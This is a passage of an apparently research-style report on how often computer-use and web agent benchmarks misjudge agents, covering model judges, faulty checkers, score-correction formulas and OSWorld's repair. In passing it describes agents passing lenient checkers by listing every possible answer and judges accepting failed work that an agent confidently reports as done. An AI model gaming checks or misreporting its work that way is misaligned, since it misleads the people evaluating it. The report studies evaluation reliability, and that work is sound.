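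The checkers did better than every judge that only read the trajectory. VAGEN, which can open files and run commands on the machine after the agent has finished, judged about eight more attempts correctly than the checkers did. It agreed with people on 93.4% of attempts by UI-TARS, a weaker agent from another company, so its lead did not come from a model favoring its own work. The checkers' only errors were rejections of correct work, whereas VAGEN made both kinds of error. A benchmark that switched from its checkers to VAGEN would become slightly more accurate but start to accept some failed work.

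The judges look less accurate than they are when they are measured against the checkers instead of people. FullTrajEval passed about 59 attempts that the checkers had failed, and the people agreed with FullTrajEval on about half of them. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports the same effect for a judge that picks the best of several attempts at a task. Its accuracy was 78.4% according to OSWorld's checkers and 92.8% after people inspected the disputed cases.

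Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OSReward* that even the best judges disagree with desktop benchmarks' own checkers on about a quarter of verdicts. They mainly blame judges that are too lenient, though they accept that the checkers are imperfect too. The results from Cui and colleagues suggest that checker errors cause a good part of the disagreement.

Judges do tend to be lenient, however. Sun and colleagues compared 27 judges with human labels, rather than a checker's verdicts, on 1,019 trajectories from web, phone, Windows and Ubuntu tasks. Three people labelled each trajectory, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Across all the judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict 89.7% of the time.

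The judges seem to rely heavily on the agent's account of what it did. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, whereas changing which screenshots they received changed it by less than half a point. Judges can therefore easily mistake a failed attempt for a success when the agent confidently reports that it succeeded. On 284 trajectories that the researchers selected for difficulty, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time. About 70% of those attempts had failed, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have been about as accurate.

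Judges still need screenshots. Sun and colleagues always left the judge at least one. When Dong and colleagues removed all screenshots for two judges reviewing 150 recorded failures, the judges changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts. One judge then detected 8 false rejections instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

Model judges also sometimes give different verdicts on the same trajectory, which programs usually don't. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same trajectories, with some randomness in its replies, 6–9% of its verdicts changed. A majority vote among the three best judges improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

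A more capable model does not remove the trade-off between strict and lax either. Rosset and colleagues tested judges on 140 attempts at web tasks that experts had labelled:

| Judge | Model | Failed attempts that it accepted | Successful attempts that it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
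| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier, the researchers' own system | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

The newer model made both older judges much stricter, but the overall accuracy of WebVoyager's judge rose only from 67% to 70%. The Universal Verifier improved on both judges by changing the procedure. It writes its criteria before it is shown the attempt, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and checks the agent's claims against those screenshots. It still rejected about a third of the successful attempts. While developing it, the researchers found that models often wrote "phantom criteria", requirements that the task never stated. The program that checks the Boston car rental task makes the same mistake by requiring a noon pick-up.

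The human labels are not perfect either, since people evidently overlook errors when they review long trajectories. In a second test, outside annotators judged web attempts first on their own and then after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because the reasoning pointed to an error they had missed. Some annotators may just have deferred to a confident explanation.

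Judges do better with narrow questions. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare paperwork, GPT-5.4 judged single subtasks and agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time, as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, reports 90.5% agreement between its judge and human reviewers over 4,390 decisions on individual criteria. Both arrived at an overall pass rate of 11.8%, although their partial scores for a single attempt differed by 8.4 points on average. Overall scores can match even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

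*OSWorld 2.0* uses judges in this limited way, for yes-or-no questions that a program can't settle, such as whether an email suits its context. The designers tested each judge's instructions on correct results and on wrong results that resemble them, and models decide at most half of any task's score. *EVIDENT* (2026), which examines whether agents' claims are based on what they saw, found that three judges matched human labels on 88% to 92% of 126 trajectories, but had more trouble with evidence in icons, images or layouts than with text.

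## How often benchmark verdicts are wrong

Researchers have looked for errors in agent benchmarks by reading the tasks, rejudging recorded attempts, and testing the checkers directly. In OSWorld, about one task in ten has a serious error. In a small sample of attempts marked as failures on OSWorld-Verified, about one in six was wrongly marked. Results for other benchmarks range from no errors to defects in a third of the checkers.

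These percentages measure different things, so each should be read alongside what the reviewers counted. Several reviews also covered only failures, so they could find reasons to raise a score but not to lower it.

### Faulty tasks

In July 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions about whether a benchmark's tasks are sound, its checkers are accurate and its developers report its weaknesses. The paper applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, with the checking in seven and with the reporting in all ten.

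OSWorld lost points because some checkers depended on live web pages, which had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. It also lost points because its checkers ignore harmful side effects and because it has no automatic solver, a program that proves each task is possible by completing it.

The checklist paper found errors that raised scores in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites such as a shop and a forum. Some checkers only look for the right answer somewhere in the reply, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. On tasks with no valid answer, the model that judged the replies accepted an empty one. On another task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. It gave two times that added up to 53 minutes, and the judge accepted them although the reference answer was 63 minutes. The paper estimated that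 WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

The checklist relies partly on what benchmark authors write about their own work. OSWorld got full credit for correct gold answers and solvable tasks because Xie and colleagues reported that people had verified both. Epoch AI later inspected the tasks and found exceptions, including the wrong median price described earlier.

Epoch AI concluded that about 10% of tasks, or roughly 36 of the 361 it reviewed, had serious errors after the July 2025 repair. The 361 tasks exclude those that use Google Drive. One reviewer checked all of them for serious errors, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample of those decisions. Epoch AI based its percentages on how often the two agreed.

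Epoch AI counted an error as serious if it made the task invalid. Its examples include wrong gold answers, checkers that are much too strict or too lax, questions that don't ask for any action, and instructions too ambiguous to resolve. It did not count unclear instructions that had a reasonable best guess, so a stricter reviewer would have reported a higher figure.

Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed 72% of them in the original study. That limit is doubtful, since people sometimes pass an ambiguous task by correctly guessing what the instruction means.

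The 10% figure comes without a margin of error, because Epoch AI does not report how many tasks the second reviewer saw or how often the two reviewers disagreed. Reviewers who inspect a task can also miss faults that appear only when an agent attempts it, such as a program that loads too slowly. And because the 10% includes both checkers that are too strict and checkers that are too lax, it does not show whether the faults raise or lower scores overall.

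### Recorded failures that were wrong

A faulty task changes a score only if it leads to a wrong verdict. To measure how often that happens, Dong and colleagues re-judged 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Of these, 57 came from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified and 93 from the web attempts that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues collected for *AgentRewardBench* (2025).

Two models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read the reasoning, actions and screenshots from each attempt. They labelled each attempt a genuine failure, a false rejection, a broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus a random 30 on which they had agreed. When the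 two groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the rest. For the other 46 attempts, Dong and colleagues kept the label both models had chosen.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 9.8–29.4% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
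| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 4.5–32.1% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0–13.8% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
| All five | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10.4–22.0% |

Dong and colleagues give an interval only for the combined figures. The intervals for single benchmarks in the table come from the same method, the Wilson interval. For a share p found in a sample of n attempts, its limits are

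(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For OSWorld-Verified, the reviewers found wrong verdicts in 10 of 57 failures, which gives a confidence interval of 9.8% to 29.4% for the true share. Even for WorkArena, where they found no wrong verdicts, the true share could be as high as 13.8%.

The intervals account only for chance in drawing the sample. Dong and colleagues picked OSWorld-Verified failures from each application in turn, so small applications such as VLC make up a larger share of the sample than of the benchmark. The two broken-task verdicts may also concern the same task, because the sample combines three agents' runs and Dong and colleagues describe only one impossible OSWorld task, the one about the missing battery.

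The raters' disagreements add more uncertainty. The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the attempts, but most attempts were genuine failures, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models' kappa was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement.

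On the 104 attempts that people also labelled, the two human groups agreed 85.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement between a human group and a model was much weaker, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.32. These attempts were harder than average because they included every attempt on which the models had disagreed. Claude Sonnet marked 8 of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group marked 14 each, and the other human group marked 21.

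Without screenshots, the two model raters detected far fewer false rejections, and their kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.60. A review that uses only text records would therefore probably make the checkers look more accurate than they are.

Cui and colleagues reviewed a full set of OSWorld-Verified results rather than a sample. One annotator identified 37 false rejections and the other identified 35. They agreed on 34, which is 9.4% of all the verdicts, including passes. The two annotators agreed more closely than Dong and colleagues' human groups, possibly because both do research on computer-use agents and the attempts had not been selected for being hard to judge.

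Gan, He and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent review of WebArena in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 of the WebArena tasks that make up WebArena-Lite, using four set-ups with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions. The agent kept a written memory of its progress in all four set-ups, and in two it also received hints about the usual procedure.

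Gan and colleagues then reviewed every failure. They changed a failure to a success only if the records showed that the agent had met the request and the checker had rejected the result for a reason such as the format of the answer. They gave the most weight to the state of the website, then to screenshots, and never accepted the agent's own claims alone. For example, an agent that entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report still failed.

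| Set-up | Original successes | Successes after review | Failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 of 116 (7.8%) |
| Memory and hints, 15 actions | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 of 116 (10.3%) |
| Memory, 25 actions | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 of 122 (11.5%) |
| Memory and hints, 25 actions | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 of 114 (10.5%) |

In total, Gan and colleagues overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10.0%. These may come from fewer than 47 faulty tasks, because the same checker could reject correct work in all four set-ups. They showed a second reviewer only the ambiguous cases and did not report how often reviewers agreed. Their 10.0% is less than half the rate Dong and colleagues found for WebArena, but it lies within the wide interval around that rate.

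### Defective checkers

Researchers can also test a checker without waiting for an agent to run into its faults. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas*, a study of how to generate checkers automatically. The benchmarks they tested included Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks in real software. They examined the checkers of the 82 public tasks that can run without a display, about 43,000 lines of code.

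An AI agent read each checker and listed 723 suspected defects, eight of which cited code that did not exist. A second AI agent then tried to refute the findings, with any doubt counting against them, and only 158 remained. Most of the rejected findings described intended behaviour or exaggerated how serious a problem was.

For 70 of the surviving findings, Zhang and colleagues ran the real checker on a solution designed to expose the defect. These tests confirmed 36 findings and refuted two. One test failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because even the reference solution did not get full marks on the researchers' machines.

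The 36 confirmed findings concern 27 of the 82 checkers, or 33%. If the findings that survived without a conclusive test are also correct, the total rises to 62 checkers, or 76%. The true figure is probably in between. Nearly all the conclusive tests confirmed the finding, but the remaining findings may be less reliable, because the defects that are easiest to demonstrate may also be the clearest.

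Of the 158 surviving findings, 91 would make a checker too lenient and 29 too strict. Another 19 concern a missing check, 14 a crash or undefined behaviour, and five inconsistent results. One lenient checker compared only five totals from a set of customer transactions, so it gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to an "unknown customer". Another accepted an analysis of survival times in which random numbers had replaced the real data. One overly strict checker gave 0 to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers.

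The method may exaggerate how much more common leniency is. A reader of the code can often see that a check is missing, but has to imagine an unexpected correct solution to notice that the checker would reject it.

Zhang and colleagues also found lenient checkers in a programming benchmark called DeepSWE. They took each task's correct solution and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks.

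These results do not contradict Cui and colleagues, who found no false acceptances on OSWorld-Verified. The two studies covered different benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues designed wrong solutions to get past the checkers, while Cui and colleagues reviewed an agent's actual submissions.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

| Reviewers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OSWorld tasks with serious errors | about 10% of 361 tasks |
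| Dong and colleagues | false rejections and broken tasks, OSWorld-Verified | 17.5% of 57 failed attempts |
| Cui and colleagues | false rejections by OSWorld-Verified's checkers | 9.4% of 361 attempts, passed or failed |
| Gan and colleagues | false rejections by WebArena-Lite's checkers | 10.0% of 468 failed attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues | defective checkers in Agents' Last Exam | 32.9% of 82 checkers |

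Three of these results are close to 10%, but they don't confirm one another because one is a share of tasks, another a share of all attempts, and the third a share of failures. An average of all five results would not measure any of these shares.

Suppose that 36 of OSWorld's 361 tasks have checkers that reject some correct results. A weak agent that can't complete any of the 36 gets no wrong verdicts from them, since it deserves to fail. A strong agent might complete all 36 in ways that the checkers reject and get 36 wrong verdicts. About 10% of the tasks are faulty in both cases, but the share of wrong verdicts is 0% for the weak agent and 10% for the strong one. With broken tasks, such as the battery task, even the weakest agent's failure is not its own fault.

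The share of failures that are wrong depends even more on the agent. If b failures are wrong and g are genuine, that share is

b / (b + g).

If an agent has 20 wrong failures and 230 genuine ones, 8% of its failures are wrong. For a better agent with the same 20 wrong failures but only 40 genuine ones, the share is 33% on the same benchmark. The number of wrong failures would probably grow too, because a better agent submits more correct work for faulty checkers to reject. The 17.5% that Dong and colleagues found therefore describes the three agents in their sample and could be too low for a stronger one.

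The error rate also depends on the denominator. Cui and colleagues' 34 false rejections are 9.4% of all verdicts, but they would be 23% of the agent's failures if it had failed 150 tasks.

### What reviews of failures miss

Suppose that a checker passes P of N attempts. Of those passes, a are false acceptances, and r of the failures are false rejections. The correct success rate is

(P − a + r) / N.

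A review that covers only failures can find wrong failures (r) but not wrong passes (a). The corrected score is then (P + r)/N, which is never lower than the original and is too high by a/N. Excluding broken tasks from the total also raises the score if reviewers look for them only among failures. Reviewers' own mistakes don't cancel out either, because wrongly overturning a failure raises the score and wrongly confirming one leaves it unchanged.

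Dong et al. and Gan et al. both reviewed only failures. Gan et al. mention that one task may have started with changes left over from the previous run, and that the hints for another nearly gave away part of the answer. Either problem could have produced an undeserved pass.

Lù and colleagues had six experts judge 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks, including both passes and failures. A second annotator also judged some of these attempts and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

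The researchers compared the checkers with the experts on 1,106 of these attempts. The checkers' precision was 83.8%, which means that the experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes. Their recall was 55.9%, which means that the checkers passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, breaks these rates down by benchmark. Together with the success rates that Lù and colleagues report, they make it possible to work out the number of wrong verdicts:

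| Benchmark | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 17 of 81 (21%) | 55 of 229 (24%) |
| VisualWebArena | 8 of 54 (15%) | 33 of 222 (15%) |
| WorkArena++ | 4 of 24 (17%) | 32 of 324 (10%) |
| All five benchmarks | 32 of 197 (16%) | 130 of 909 (14%) |

A pass was about as likely to be wrong as a failure. There were four times as many wrong failures as wrong passes mainly because the agents failed far more often than they passed. On WebArena, correcting only the failures would raise the success rate from 26.1% to 43.9%, while correcting the passes as well would raise it to only 38.4%. Reviewing failures alone would therefore have correctly shown that the original rate was too low, but overstated the corrected rate by 5.5 points.

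These counts also help explain why the checklist paper judged WebArena's scores to be too high. The paper noted that WebArena's checkers could be lenient, but credited the benchmark with handling differently worded answers because its creators had described a standard answer format. Lù and colleagues found that this often failed in practice. When a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, the checker rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name.

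Dong and colleagues drew their web sample from the same collection, and their results for WebArena and VisualWebArena are close to the experts'. The experts' labels do not separate broken tasks from other failures. Lù and colleagues asked whether the agent had achieved the goal, so an attempt that ended at a CAPTCHA counted as an ordinary failure. Dong and colleagues had a separate label for broken tasks and applied it to five of the 23 AssistantBench failures they reviewed.

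The experts' labels are not fully reliable either. Rosset and colleagues had another expert re-check 30 attempts that the original experts had labelled successful, and this expert judged eight of them (27%, Wilson interval 14% to 44%) to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one showing a phone screenshot. If the original experts were too generous this often, the table understates how many of the checkers' passes were wrong and overstates how many of their failures were wrong.

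Cui and colleagues reviewed every pass by one agent on OSWorld-Verified and found no errors, which is reassuring but doesn't cover other agents. Reviewing passes becomes more important as agents improve. At a success rate of 83.5%, which Claude Opus 4.8 reached in mid-2026, 361 tasks produce about 301 passes and 60 failures. If 5% of those passes and 25% of those failures were wrong, about 15 attempts each, the errors would cancel out in the overall score.

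Reviewers of passing runs could also look for problems that most checkers ignore. They could see whether an agent that replied FAIL to an infeasible task understood why it was impossible, and whether an agent that finished a task damaged other files.

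## How errors in tasks and checkers change the reported score

A leaderboard reports success rates without the error rates of the tasks and checkers. Simple arithmetic relating the two shows that the same faults usually lower a strong agent's score by more points than a weak agent's, and that repairing a benchmark can raise scores even if no agent has improved.

### From true ability to reported score

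The calculation uses four shares, each between 0 and 1:

- q is the share of tasks that are broken, on which every agent scores 0.
- p is the agent's true success rate on the remaining tasks.
- b is the false-rejection rate, the share of correct results that the checkers fail.
- a is the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong results that the checkers pass.

Only the sound tasks, which make up 1 − q of the benchmark, can earn points. The agent gets a share p of them right, and the checkers pass 1 − b of those results. It gets the other 1 − p wrong, and the checkers pass a share a of those. This gives

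reported score = (1 − q)(p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

Collecting the terms that contain p turns this into the equation of a straight line:

reported score = (1 − q)a + (1 − q)(1 − a − b)p.

A perfect agent has p = 1, so its expected score is (1 − q)(1 − b), which is the benchmark's ceiling. False acceptances don't affect this ceiling, because a perfect agent never submits wrong work. An agent that gets everything wrong has an expected score of (1 − q)a.

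For each point of real improvement, the reported score rises by (1 − q)(1 − a − b) points, which is the slope of the line. If the slope is 0.8, an agent that improves by ten points appears to improve by eight. If the slope were 0, the checkers would pass right and wrong work equally often, and the score would contain no information about the agent.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark must be at least as high as the best published score. The highest OSWorld-Verified result that Aggarwal and colleagues list is 86.1%. If the checkers accepted no wrong work from that agent, broken tasks and false rejections together lowered its score by at most 13.9 points. Epoch AI's estimate that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors fits within that limit.

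### A repair that helps the stronger agent more

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and that its checkers reject 10% of correct results and accept 3% of wrong ones. The maintainers then fix every broken task and reduce wrongful rejections to 2% and wrongful acceptances to 1%. The same two agents, unchanged, take the benchmark before and after the repair.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Perfect agent |
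|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Reported before the repair | 44.2% | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Reported after the repair | 49.5% | 88.3% | 98.0% |
| Apparent improvement | 5.3 points | 11.1 points | 12.5 points |

The faulty benchmark's score for the weaker agent is 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.442. The stronger agent gains about twice as much from the repair because it produces more correct work, some of which the old checkers rejected, and because it can complete more of the tasks that used to be broken. The true gap between the two agents is 40 points, but the measured gap is 33 points on the faulty benchmark and 39 on the repaired one.

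Someone who compared the stronger agent's old and new scores could easily mistake the 11-point gain for progress. In this example, any agent with a true success rate below about 13% loses points instead, because the repair removes more undeserved passes than it adds deserved ones.

The formula assumes that all agents face the same error rates, but real agents may not. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the checkers require, and ran three agents on both versions. GPT-5's score rose from 57.6% to 68.1% and Kimi 2.5's from 50.8% to 55.5%. The score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three, rose only from 70.2% to 73.1%.

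After the researchers reworded the vague instructions, the order of the three agents stayed the same, but the gap between GPT-5 and Claude shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0. Claude may already have been better at guessing what the original instructions meant, in which case their vagueness had lowered its score less. The new wording could also have made some tasks easier, since the researchers took details from the checkers' code, although they tried not to give the solutions away.

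### Working back to a corrected score

Most audits of computer-use benchmarks review only failures. Let R be the reported score, f the share of failures that were false rejections, and k the share caused by broken tasks. Failures make up 1 − R of all attempts. The correction counts the false rejections as passes and removes the broken tasks from the total:

corrected score = (R + f(1 − R)) / (1 − k(1 − R)).

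In the OSWorld-Verified sample that Dong and colleagues reviewed, f is 14.0% and k is 3.5%, so an agent with a reported score of 60% would have a corrected score of 66.5%. The sample is small, so its 95% interval is wide and would put the corrected score anywhere from about 64% to 72% if every wrong failure became a pass.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers judged the attempts correctly, that the failures they read were a fair sample, that the checkers passed no wrong work, and that the shares f and k apply to the agent in question.

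This last assumption can easily fail. In the invented example, 17.5% of the weaker agent's failures are wrong before the repair (by coincidence, the same figure as in the real audit), compared with 59.5% of the stronger agent's. Correcting each agent's score with its own shares gives 51.5% for the weaker agent and 90.3% for the stronger one, both slightly too high because of the false acceptances. Applying the weaker agent's shares to the stronger agent would give 80.8%, more than nine points below its true success rate.

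If reviewers have judged both passes and failures, they can estimate a and b and solve the original formula for p:

p = (R / (1 − q) − a) / (1 − a − b).

For the stronger agent before the repair, this gives (0.772 / 0.95 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 90%. Without the adjustment for broken tasks, the formula is a standard correction from medical statistics for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that judge other models' work, estimating the error rates from a separate set of answers whose correct verdicts are known.

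Dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies any error in the other numbers. The effect is small in the invented example but large for the older web judge described earlier. That judge accepted 45% of failed attempts and rejected 24% of successful ones, so the divisor is only 0.31, and an error of one point in the reported score becomes an error of more than three points in the corrected score.

Borrowed error rates are particularly risky for comparing two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model judge two others' answers to biology exam questions. The correction's divisor was 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for the other, whose right answers the judge could barely tell from its wrong ones. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction that used the same error rates for both models indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was better.

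The correction can't identify which verdicts are wrong, but correcting the average is sometimes enough. Sumyk and Kosovan trained computer-use agents on a model judge's verdicts, replacing each verdict of 0 or 1 with (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b). With the error rates from the invented example, a pass would become 1.11 and a failure −0.03. Across three desktop benchmarks, agents trained on corrected verdicts scored 5.1 points higher on average than agents trained on the raw ones.

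### Why repeated runs do not remove the errors

Researchers often run an agent several times and average the scores. This reduces the effect of luck, such as a program that happens to load slowly, but does little about faulty tasks and checkers. The virtual machine without a battery lacks one on every run. An agent that always names the mountain photograph "Mount Huashan.jpg" will fail every time if the checker's list omits that name. With more runs, the average approaches the reported score in the formula, not the true success rate.

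Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, none of which need a live website. The agent got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in no runs. On average, it got full credit on 87.2% of the tasks per run.

If failures had been random and equally likely on every task, the agent would have passed only about 25 tasks in all five runs, and the chance of failing any given task five times would have been about 1 in 29,000. The six repeated failures must therefore have had causes that persisted from run to run. A stable score can also be misleading. Four of the five runs had the same average score with partial credit, 91.62%, but the scores would have been just as consistent if the checkers had been wrong about all six tasks.

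The results do not show that the six tasks are broken. An agent would also fail a task every time if it lacked a necessary skill or always misread an instruction in the same way. A harness that always garbled the same keystroke would have the same effect, although Aggarwal and colleagues had corrected the input errors they found.

Two details suggest that at least some of the six tasks work. The agent's best attempts at them earned a total of 1.81 points of partial credit out of a possible six, so it earned some credit on at least two of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with faster screenshots, the agent passed 45 of the 50 tasks at least once, compared with 44 before, so at least one of the six can be passed. To explain the others, someone would have to read the trajectories and inspect the final files, or find a different agent or a person who can complete the tasks.

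Other agents are much less consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld with the Agent S3 harness. It passed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. With such an agent, a checker error can be mistaken for random variation in the agent's performance. In the double-spacing task described earlier, an agent that selects both paragraphs together on one run and separately on the next could pass one run and fail the other, even though its work was equally good both times.

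### When errors change the ranking

If two agents face the same q, a and b, the difference between their reported scores is

(1 − q)(1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂).

As long as the slope is positive, the better agent has the higher expected score. Shared errors therefore shift scores and shrink the gaps between agents, but reverse their order only by chance.

Checker errors can change the ranking of agents when they affect some agents more than others. Suppose one agent completes 80% of tasks correctly but uses unusual methods, so the checkers reject 15% of its correct work. Another completes 75% correctly with the expected methods, and the checkers reject only 5% of its correct work. If there are no other errors, the reported scores are 68.0% and 71.3%, so the agent that completes fewer tasks correctly ranks higher.

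*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found a large scoring error in a public leaderboard's results for TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer. The benchmark scores a conversation only after it has formally ended. A harness built for the benchmark nearly always triggered that ending, but a general-purpose harness often closed its conversations in another way. As a result, the benchmark scored only 51% of the general-purpose harness's conversations and recorded the rest as failures.

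In the published results, the general-purpose harness was 13 points behind on tasks that involve the database. When Liu scored the missing conversations under the same rule, the harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Much of the gain came from tasks that the benchmark passes whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged, which is a lenient test. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose from 28% to 33%.

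False acceptances can also distort a ranking. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a harness that scored customer-service conversations after they had ended. By then, the benchmark had replaced the agent's database with one containing the correct solution to calculate its own score, and had not restored the original. As a result, the harness often graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this over 4,320 conversations reduced the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent came first.

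If the correction removed only undeserved passes, about five in six conversations that should have failed had passed. At that rate, a true difference of ten points between two agents would shrink to less than two, so even small differences in how the fault affected each agent could determine which one ranked higher.

Agents near the top of a leaderboard often score so closely that a few verdicts decide their ranks. *UTBoost* (2025) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. The leading agent lost seven undeserved passes and the runner-up lost three, so their scores fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 agents that turn questions into database queries, and correcting the tasks changed their ranks by five places on average.

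When a correction changes the ranking of agents, the new ranking isn't necessarily right. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, applied stricter tests to the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing solutions and reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose scores had differed. But deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs. The order of neighbouring agents was mostly noise both before and after the correction.

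Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, and afterwards only five were.

Nobody has published false rejections for individual agents, so Dong, Zhan and Hu simulated them. When every agent had the same false-rejection rate, from 5% to 25%, no two agents adjacent in the ranking became distinguishable. When rates differed between agents, adjacent agents became distinguishable in at most 9% of the simulations. On OSWorld-Verified itself, the two leading agents stood apart from the rest of the top group, but no agent was significantly better than the one directly below it.

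## How tasks and checkers are repaired

A formula can correct an agent's score only if someone has measured the checker's error rates for that agent, and researchers rarely have. Repairing the tasks and checkers is a more direct remedy. Maintainers have to confirm each fault, decide what to change, and avoid creating new faults. Some benchmark designers now also test their tasks much more heavily before release.

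### How XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before it released OSWorld in April 2024, and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. By mid-2025 it had still collected about 300 reports of problems. They came from Moonshot AI, OpenAI, ByteDance, Anthropic, Simular and HUD, among others, which all build or test computer-use agents. The repair then went as follows:

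1. The team checked each report to confirm that the task really had a fault.
2. If it did, the team changed the checker where that was enough, and reworded the instruction only when it saw no alternative.
3. The team recorded its checks and changes in a public spreadsheet, the OSWorld fix log.
4. The team ran a range of agents on the repaired tasks and published new scores.

The work took about ten people roughly two months. If they all worked full-time, that is about 3,200 hours, or more than ten hours per report, compared with about 1,800 hours to create the whole benchmark.

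Changing the checker first keeps the agent's task the same, so old and new scores are easier to compare. It can also let evaluators re-score recorded attempts with the corrected checker, whereas changing the instruction would require agents to attempt the task again.

Like an audit that reviews only failures, the reports probably underreport passes that agents didn't deserve. Most of these companies build agents that are scored on OSWorld. A company that studies its agent's failures will notice when a checker rejects correct work, but it has less reason to check whether the agent's passes were correct.

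Many other users never report faults. XLANG Lab found that people tended to fix their own copies of the benchmark, because they gained nothing by submitting corrections, and that some altered tasks to raise their scores. In response, it set up a shared evaluation platform on Amazon's cloud and began running other teams' agents itself for a leaderboard of verified results.

### The main techniques

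| Technique | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page's address, not its structure | searches on websites that change their layout | the checker looked for elements in the page's code | the checker reads fields in the page's address |
| Accept several gold answers | join two CSV files | the checker expected one treatment of the second header | any valid treatment passes |
| Tolerate harmless differences | fill in amounts of money | a missing "$" sign could cause a failure | the checker ignores the sign |
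| Allow for the calendar | make a reservation | the booking period was four months | the period is at least eight months |
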